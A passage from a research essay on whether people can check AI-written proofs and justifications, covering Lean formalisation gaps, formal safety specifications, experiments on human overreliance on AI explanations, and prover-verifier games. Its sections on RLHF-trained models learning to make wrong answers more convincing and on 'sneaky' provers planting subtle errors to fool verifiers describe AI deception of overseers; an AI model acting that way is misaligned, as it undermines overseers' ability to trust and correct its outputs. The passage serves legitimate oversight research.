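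On their account, formalisation "merely shifts the burden of trust from the proofs to the statements and definitions". "Merely" seems too strong, because the shift can save a great deal of reading. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. But the shift also concentrates the risk. Thousands of theorems depend on the definitions in mathlib, Lean's main library, and Klowden and Tao mention the possibility that someone could subtly manipulate one of them. Mathlib has some protection because many people read and reuse its definitions, which isn't true of definitions that a model has just written for a single theorem.

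### A correct formal proof of a wrong argument

Even when the specification is right, the readable proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

The deliberately faulty proof contains two false claims, that p(x) factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative when x is at least −1. At x = 0, p(x) equals 1 but the product equals −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. The theorem still holds because the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative when x is at least −1.

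They gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct factorisation and returned a correct Lean proof. Someone who saw only the faulty text and Lean's approval would naturally conclude that the text was correct.

The same thing can happen to a correct proof. For example, if we multiply the symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) by itself, the diagonal entries of the product add up to a² + 2b² + c², which can't be negative. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a proof that first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries remain. The model's Lean version skips that step and adds the squares directly, as we just did, so Lean hasn't checked the supplied proof, although it is also correct.

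Bastounis and colleagues trace this to how these systems work. The system drafts a formal proof using the readable one as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the specification will pass, whether or not it follows the readable one. If the readable proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Translating the finished Lean proof back into ordinary language only partly solves the problem. The translation starts out closer to the checked proof than the original argument did, but someone still has to confirm that it means the same thing as the Lean proof. Readers who want to know whether the original argument was right also have to compare that argument with the checked proof.

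### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's announcement of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations turned this question into a dispute about a famous theorem. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The readable report is 166 pages long. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said three days after the announcement that the problem "has apparently been settled".

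The specification matters here too. The prize problem has several versions, and OpenAI's construction addresses those in which an outside force drives the fluid. By "the Navier–Stokes problem", most people mean the versions without such a force. Lean can't check which version a headline refers to, so a person has to.

Bastounis and colleagues went beyond the main theorem and compared individual steps of the paper with the Lean code. One step concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative of φ in a fixed direction and F is a known function. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The related Lean results are weaker because they need derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

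The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and each extra bounded derivative of F shrinks the bound on the wave by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the bound falls like 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero grows like r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, and that sum is finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary result that uses a sum of terms like 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth derivative.

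The paper's argument for four derivatives looks sound, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong. But a reader who wants to be sure of it has to check it by hand. If another mathematician later cites the lemma for a function with only m + 4 derivatives under control, the Lean code does not support that use.

The paper's other main example comes from a proof that two solutions of the equations must coincide. Let w be the difference between the two velocities. The paper bounds a term that involves the pressure by an expression in B, which measures the size of w in a certain region. The Lean bound also contains A, which measures how steeply w varies there. The paper shows that A controls B, but not the reverse, so one can't recover the paper's bound from the Lean one.

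The methods also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about the operators that relate pressure to velocity, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators. This requires an extra derivative, which is where A comes from. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, whereas the paper's bound holds at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues call the manual comparison delicate and highly time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra identified each discrepancy in just over three minutes, though the questioners had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation.

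Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the readable proof is correct, and they concede that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. A formal proof may establish the same theorem by a different argument. OpenAI describes its repository's contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems. The criticism applies to anyone who treats the Lean code as a check of the paper's 166 pages.

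The concession also depends on the specification being right. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September 2026, independent review, including confirmation that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim, was incomplete. The first two follow-up papers by other researchers used the construction without checking the proof.

The same caution applies to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. If a manuscript has a Lean proof and someone has confirmed the specification, readers have very good reason to believe the main theorem. They have less reason to trust a lemma or method that appears only in the text. Mathematicians often want these lemmas and methods more than the theorem itself.

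### Can any translator guarantee the same meaning?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the problem has no general solution. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if n exists; otherwise r is undefined and the remark isn't about anything. To preserve the meaning, a translator must therefore find out whether n exists. For nine or more unknowns, no program can do this for every such equation, even with an oracle for the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops. With the oracle, the program could test n = 0, then n = 1, and so on, but this search would never end if the equation had a solution for every n.

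Lean does not detect the problem. Take the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. For every n it has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the number that the textbook defines doesn't exist. A translation can still define it with a standard Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The general theorem uses the Solvability Complexity Index, a scale that counts how many successive limits an algorithm needs. The halting problem needs one. An algorithm can run a program for longer and longer, answering "it doesn't stop" until the program stops. The answer is eventually right, but nobody can tell from a "doesn't stop" whether more time would change it. Informally, the theorem is that no finite number of limits is enough to resolve every ambiguity of this kind in mathematical text, so translation that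 always preserves meaning is harder than any problem on the finite part of the scale.

This result covers all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often translators go wrong on the ones people write. Human translators can't settle every such case either, but they don't always have to. In the textbook example, a careful translator could add an explicit condition to the remark, "if such an n exists". That isn't quite the book's claim, but an overseer can see the condition and decide whether to accept it.

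The practical evidence so far is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Lean users soon disputed this in a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry the project had proved exactly what mathlib already contained. These are individual readers' judgments, not a systematic audit. But Meta's project had included checks that the translation preserved the original meaning, and other AI systems had done most of them.

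People still need to compare the meanings, at least until someone measures how reliably AI systems do it. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose having both people and agents recheck a random sample of comparisons to find out how often each gets it wrong. That would give overseers an error rate for the one step that Lean cannot check.

### Verified proofs that explain little

Some mathematicians think verified proofs are missing something even when the specification is right. Klowden and Tao describe how experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" well before they have checked the steps. They draw on the mathematician William Thurston, who stressed that a good proof provides understanding. Such a proof explains to the reader how the hypotheses lead to the conclusion, including which parts matter most, which are new, and which are routine.

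The story also makes the proof more robust. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but a reader who understands the strategy can often repair the error. Understanding the strategy also helps the reader judge whether the argument would work in other settings.

Klowden and Tao worry that a system trained only to produce formally correct proofs will write "odorless" ones. These would look like well-written human proofs and pass formal checks, but give far less insight than a reader would expect. They mention the AI system AlphaProof, whose proofs for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad passed verification in Lean but contained numerous redundant or inexplicable steps.

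In the Banach-lattice group's own research, a model quickly constructed a function with a property the group needed. The construction was technical and the mathematicians doubted it, so they checked it in Lean, and within 48 hours they had what they call a "certificate" that the theorem was correct. With Thurston in mind, de Dios Pont and colleagues write that they still didn't feel they had a proof. They went back to understand the argument, generalise it, and find the sources of its ideas, which the model had left out entirely.

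Formalisation doesn't always have this effect. The group's original proof for an earlier paper was so hard to formalise that they worked with language models to find a simpler one. The new proof was more elementary, though perhaps less illuminating, and they published both proofs.

*Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) describes turning a machine's proof into one for people. Chen, Cummins and colleagues work at Axiom Math, which develops AxiomProver. They gave the system a theorem about prime numbers in ordinary language, and it wrote both the specification and a Lean proof of about 3,500 lines without human help. More than 1,000 of those lines prove one consequence of a classical theorem that a human author would simply cite.

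The Lean proof did not at first glance resemble the one in the paper, which people wrote without AI. Chen and colleagues say they had to digest the script, reconstruct the ideas behind it, and decide what to leave out. The idea they present is quite short. Apart from a few small cases, every exceptional prime up to a given size divides one particular product of whole numbers, and a number's size limits how many different prime factors it can have. A mathematician can remember that and try it on another problem. The 3,500-line Lean script contains the same idea in some form, but few readers would find it there.

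A much larger example is Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's last theorem, which takes 13 million lines of Lean, according to Bastounis and colleagues. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. The length hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the specification they have to check needs little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. Tymoczko's worry about proofs too long to survey still applies to anyone who wants to know more than that.

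An overseer who isn't a mathematician may not need to understand the proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that knowing only whether a statement is true can be useful, and that mathematicians would like to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true even if nobody could follow the proof. An engineer can likewise use a theorem in a design without understanding its proof, as long as the specification is right.

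But understanding a proof contributes to correctness as well as insight, because it is one of the best ways to find out that the specification is wrong. Anyone who reads the false disproof of Fermat's last theorem sees 0³ + 1³ = 1³ and knows at once that the specification allowed zero. Someone who reads the proof that 8,051 is "prime" notices that it tests no divisor above 10. Experts can also become suspicious when a hard problem has an easy proof, because altered definitions often produce one. An overseer who can't follow the proof loses these clues and has to find the mistake by reading the specification alone.

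### Specifications for safety

Some researchers want to apply formal verification to the behaviour of AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose controlling powerful AI by demanding machine-checkable proofs that it meets requirements chosen by people. An AI system could write the proofs, since a simple program can check them. David Dalrymple and co-authors (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

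Suppose a company uses this approach for an insulin pump. The specification is that the patient's blood glucose must never fall below 4 millimoles per litre. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 2, each dose takes full effect before the next reading, and nothing else lowers glucose. The controller gives a dose of d units only when the reading is at least 4 + 2d. If the patient starts above 4, it is easy to prove that the pump meets the specification.

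Suppose that after exercise a unit lowers this patient's glucose by 3. At a reading of 6.5 the controller may give one unit, and glucose falls to 3.5. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never delivers insulin would satisfy it. A doctor could point out both problems in a minute, without reading the proof, if someone showed her the specification and the world model in a form she could understand.

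In mathematics, a specification can be wrong only if it doesn't express what people meant. A safety proof can also fail because the world differs from the model, and no proof checker can detect that. This is a serious objection to the word "provably", though not to the method. Dalrymple and co-authors explicitly define the guarantee relative to the world model, and their framework allows quantitative guarantees, such as a bound on the probability of harm. Engineers can also choose cautious assumptions. If the company had assumed that glucose falls by at most 4 per unit of insulin, the pump would have stayed safe after exercise, but it would have waited longer before treating high glucose.

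It is much harder to write down what a general-purpose AI system must not do. A limit on blood glucose is a number, whereas "don't manipulate people" has no agreed mathematical definition. Mathematicians who formalise a theorem can build on definitions in mathlib that many people have examined, but nobody has a comparable library for harm. Narrow guarantees are still worth having, for example that a program never sends data outside a given network. But such a proof supports only the narrow claim, and a wider argument that the system is safe (a *safety case*) needs other evidence for the rest.

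A more ambitious reply is that AI systems could also write the world models and specifications. People can test a world model against data, unlike a definition in pure mathematics, and tests would catch some errors. They would be least likely to catch errors about rare or new situations, where data are scarce and people most want a guarantee. The doctor could help with the insulin pump because its assumptions fit into a few sentences about a subject she knows. If the world model had a million learned parameters, she couldn't check it by reading it, and the company would have to rely on the model's track record.

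## Do people notice errors in reasons they can read?

Reading the pump's specification helps the doctor protect her patient only if she notices the wrong assumption in it. If she had missed it, she might have felt just as sure that she understood the specification. People can feel that they understand a faulty justification as easily as a sound one, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether the justification is sound. Letting overseers read justifications protects people only if the overseers can detect faults and so make different decisions about good and bad justifications.

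Suppose an explanation leads people to accept 80% of a system's right answers instead of 70%, and 50% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. They trust the system more, so their decisions improve on average if it is usually right. But they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points.

Researchers call the acceptance of wrong AI answers *overreliance*. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and search less for evidence against it. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) warn that poor explanations can create an "illusion of understanding", and that systems which explain themselves well may gain trust while giving unreliable answers. They offer no data of their own, but several experiments have tested this.

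### Convincing whether right or wrong

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people use AI advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it improved their scores. They therefore gave 1,626 participants questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in a review or a short argument for one of the answers.

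The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence score and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants' opinions of the help were also a poor guide to its value. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw phrases picked out by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence score, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

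Training can make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge outputs from models before and after this training. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

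| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' correctness, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward. When the reading model was trained on ratings of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

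Before training, the reading model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. Some, for instance, started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Tao has complained of a similar change in mathematics, where bad work no longer looks bad. The programming model's code, by contrast, became harder to read. It used fewer helper functions, so the students relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One such program passed all of their tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

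Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness, judged against reliable answers, instead of approval. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding human approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself. For programming, though, an automatic stand-in for human approval gave the reward to programs that passed two very simple tests. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. Whether today's training has the same effect on much larger models is an open question, because developers now combine human ratings with many other signals.

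The best recent evidence about larger models concerns persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using systems that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the goal was to raise money for Save the Children, AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

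Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more: it averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

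The people who received the claims were bad at noticing which ones were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. These people were discussing politics, and nobody had asked or paid them to look for errors, so an overseer who is trying to catch mistakes should do better. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, but that is little help to an overseer who has to make a decision the same day.

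### When checking is cheap

People don't accept every wrong answer that comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to check.

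Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer of them, because following a coloured line is much easier than searching the maze.

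The researchers then gave the same kind of route as written directions, such as "left, up, right." People who saw these accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. The directions contained enough information to expose the error, but readers had to trace each step on the maze to find it. When the route instead turned blue after crossing a wall, which made errors easier to see, none of the 15 people in the group accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

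The AI was simulated, so newer models don't make these results out of date. But the task was unusually easy to oversee, because anyone can check a route through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader can verify this from a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But if an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, the reader can't verify the label from the highlighted text, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Even if the highlighting accurately shows which words influenced the system, the reader may still have to judge the whole review.

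If people can verify answers, even a poor system can help them. In Fok and Weld's example, Avery answers 80% of questions correctly alone and works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations let Avery recognise every correct answer, Avery can accept those and work out the remaining 90% alone. The combined accuracy is 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%, better than either achieves separately.

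Their evidence is a table of 29 earlier experiments. In the five experiments where the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enabled verification" after the results were known. They also treat verification as a matter of degree, so it is easy to explain any success by saying that people must have been able to verify a little. A better test is a prediction made in advance, and they offer one. If people have to say which of three exits is nearest, showing them the shortest route to the recommended exit should help little, because another exit might be nearer. Showing them the shortest route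 to each exit should help a great deal.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many systems now show users some of their chain of thought, or a summary of it, which gives overseers more to inspect. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people find errors in such reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a moral scenario, a chain of reasoning and a verdict, and had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers left some chains intact and edited others to contradict an earlier step, invent a detail or leave out a necessary step.

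Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the intact chains, only 24 points below the rate for missing steps. A reader can notice a missing step only by knowing what should have been there, whereas contradictions and invented details appear in the text. Missing steps were also the most common fault in unedited chains written by models. Confident wording lowered the odds of a reported error by about 39%, though some of the reports it prevented may have been false alarms.

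Park and colleagues found that people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system and were less likely to report an error. But agreeing with the verdict doesn't show that someone missed an error, because a person who thinks an act is wrong for their own reasons can reasonably agree with the verdict after reading a bad argument for it. The detection rates are better evidence of whether people notice errors, because the researchers knew which chains of reasoning they had altered.

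Reading an AI's reasoning can also make people rely less on their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time with no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The rise is modest, and some of the extra agreement may have been with correct advice. But if the reasoning had helped people judge when to defer, we would expect them to rely more on their own information where it mattered.

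Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found models' reasoning too long and repetitive, and had trouble following it where a model corrected itself. Several searched the web or compared the reasoning with what they already knew. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to find an AI's mistakes in grading 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

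Readers do well when the question is easy to check. In *ReTrace* (2025), people who read a model's unedited reasoning on simple questions with clear answers judged 17 of 18 correctly. Two clearer layouts did not improve the results (16 and 17 of 18), although some readers said the layouts made them more confident.

### Explanations that help without a check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave Fok and Weld's thesis a harder test by choosing people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't verify the answer. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 each saw a different kind of explanation. The acceptance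 rates below follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

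In Palod and colleagues' table, full reasoning and the arguments for and against produced the same gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that only the arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap for full reasoning arose mainly because people who saw it accepted many more right answers than people given no explanation, and hardly any more wrong ones. People who saw the arguments accepted fewer wrong answers, 47% against 53% with no explanation, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group made only about a hundred judgments of wrong answers, so chance alone could produce a six-point difference.

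If the gains are real, explanations helped people who could not have solved the problems themselves. Fok and Weld could reply that these readers partly verified the answers by checking a few steps. Readers may learn which step to check from an argument against the answer.

Other cases are harder to describe as verification. Fok and Weld themselves mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. The highlight gives the doctor a reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the diagnosis might still be right, so she has to start again from the scan. Explanations may also teach people about a system over many cases. In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, people who saw explanations of the AI's answers did about 5% better on the reviews it got wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues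 suggest that after seeing a few, participants learned to rely on the AI less.

An explanation can even make people more accurate just by persuading them to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. That may help someone choosing a driving route, but a person who has only become more willing to agree with the system isn't overseeing it.

Fok and Weld's thesis is too narrow if verifying means confirming the answer itself, because explanations can also help by exposing a bad process or pointing to a weak step. But in each case, the explanation helps because it makes wrong answers look different from right ones. Fluent prose doesn't do this if a system writes it equally well for right and wrong answers.

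### Two rates and a fair test

If accessibility is to mean more than fluency, claims that a justification is accessible must be testable. Overseers of a specified kind, given the justification and a specified amount of time, should accept most correct conclusions and reject most incorrect ones. The rates at which they do so are the human counterparts of completeness and soundness, and Kirchner and colleagues' time-limited tests of legibility follow the same idea. The overseers should also do better than similar people who see only the conclusion, because otherwise the justification hasn't helped them judge it.

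Overall accuracy can hide how many errors an overseer catches. Suppose a system is right about 950 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who accepts everything is 95% accurate but stops none of the 50 errors. Another accepts 94% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. She stops 30 errors but also rejects 57 right answers, so she is only 92.3% accurate. The first overseer is probably good enough for film recommendations, but the second may be worth the extra work for drug doses.

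The wrong answers in such a test have to resemble the ones the overseer will meet. An organisation could plant errors to measure the rates, but if the errors were crude, its staff would seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Wen and colleagues' readers accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on ratings of arguments and 65% afterwards. Testing them only on the earlier model would have badly underestimated how many of the later model's mistakes they would accept.

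## Can AI systems be trained to give reasons that weaker checkers can follow?

Wen and colleagues found that a model rewarded for human approval can learn to make its mistakes harder to see. Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded a large language model for writing solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. Their method adapts the *prover–verifier game*, which Cem Anil and co-authors proposed in 2021. A prover writes solutions, a verifier scores them, and the two are trained against each other.

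### Completeness and soundness as training goals

Let x be a problem, π(x) the prover's solution, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1. Let c(x, z) be 1 if z ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The game aims at two conditions:

- *Completeness*: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover π′ from the same family of models and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

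Ideally, the prover always finds the right answer and convinces the verifier, and no similar prover can get a wrong answer accepted. The second condition is weaker than the guarantee of Freivalds' test, which protects against every prover, however powerful, because Kirchner and colleagues want to know whether one AI system can trust another of a given size and training. Neural networks won't meet either condition exactly, so in practice the researchers look for high rates of both.

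Both conditions depend only on the final answer. The argument that 8,051 is composite because its digits add up to 14 would count as a correct solution because its conclusion is true, so a verifier could meet the conditions and still accept invalid reasoning. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could just compare answers without reading the reasoning, so the method assumes a verifier too weak to solve the problems alone.

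Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover's original training had taken about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's. They worked on grade-school maths problems with known answers. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or "sneaky", and writes a batch of solutions to each problem. The helpful role rewards right answers that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role rewards wrong answers that do.
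3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original state.

A trick that fools the verifier in one round thus becomes a training example in the next.

Each solution's reward depends on how its score, which in practice can be any number, compares with the average for its batch. A solution that doesn't beat the average gets −1, whatever its answer. For the others, the reward is the distance above the average, made positive if the answer suits the role and negative if it doesn't. Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, for an average of 2. If the first is wrong and the second is right, the rewards are −3, 1, −1 and −1. The convincing mistake gets the lowest reward, but a right answer that leaves the verifier unconvinced is penalized too. In the sneaky role, the same four solutions would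 earn 3, −1, −1 and −1.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised the answer, with a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't suit the role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise sneaky solutions without looking for errors. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout this version of the training. With the main reward, it could do so late in the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

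### The legibility tax

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same prover only to get right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes. In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator, scratch paper or internet. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

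Wen and colleagues had found that rewarding a model for right answers instead of approval made its mistakes less misleading. The two results are compatible, because rewarding only right answers trains a model neither to mislead people nor to be clear.

Checkability training avoided the decline. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the prover solved many more problems. But the prover's own accuracy had risen only about half as much as the baseline's, a loss called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the baseline.

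The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler from round to round. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is right, but a reader has to go back to the problem to see that Shawna's age should be 3 × 3.

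The evidence on whether people can catch such tricks is weak. The main study used solutions from the starting model, the baseline and the helpful prover, so none of the errors were deliberate. People saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. The contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Their finding that people caught fewer sneaky solutions in later rounds comes only from this pilot, but they report it in the abstract without that caveat. The main study therefore supports the human counterpart of soundness only for errors that were not deliberate.

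The verifier also had to be the right size. Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father rambled about "useful concepts" and then gave the ages in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't get harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate, but people in the pilot found them hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

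This could become a problem as provers improve. If the verifier has to grow with the prover, solutions may become clear to the verifier but not to people. In this experiment, solutions that were clear to a small model were also clear to people, which surprised the researchers. But most adults could solve the problems it used.

The trained verifier isn't guaranteed to resist being fooled, either. The researchers tested it by training new provers only to fool it. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack for several rounds. A longer or cleverer attack might fool the larger verifier too.

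The method's most serious limitation may be that it needs known answers. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, but overseers most need good justifications when nobody knows the answer. The method helps with such questions only if a model trained on problems with known answers also writes checkable solutions to problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on many subjects could achieve this, but they trained on only one dataset.

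### A translator for a fixed solver

Kirchner and colleagues thought their estimate of the tax might be too pessimistic, because their prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason without constraints on its form and training another to turn the result into a legible justification.

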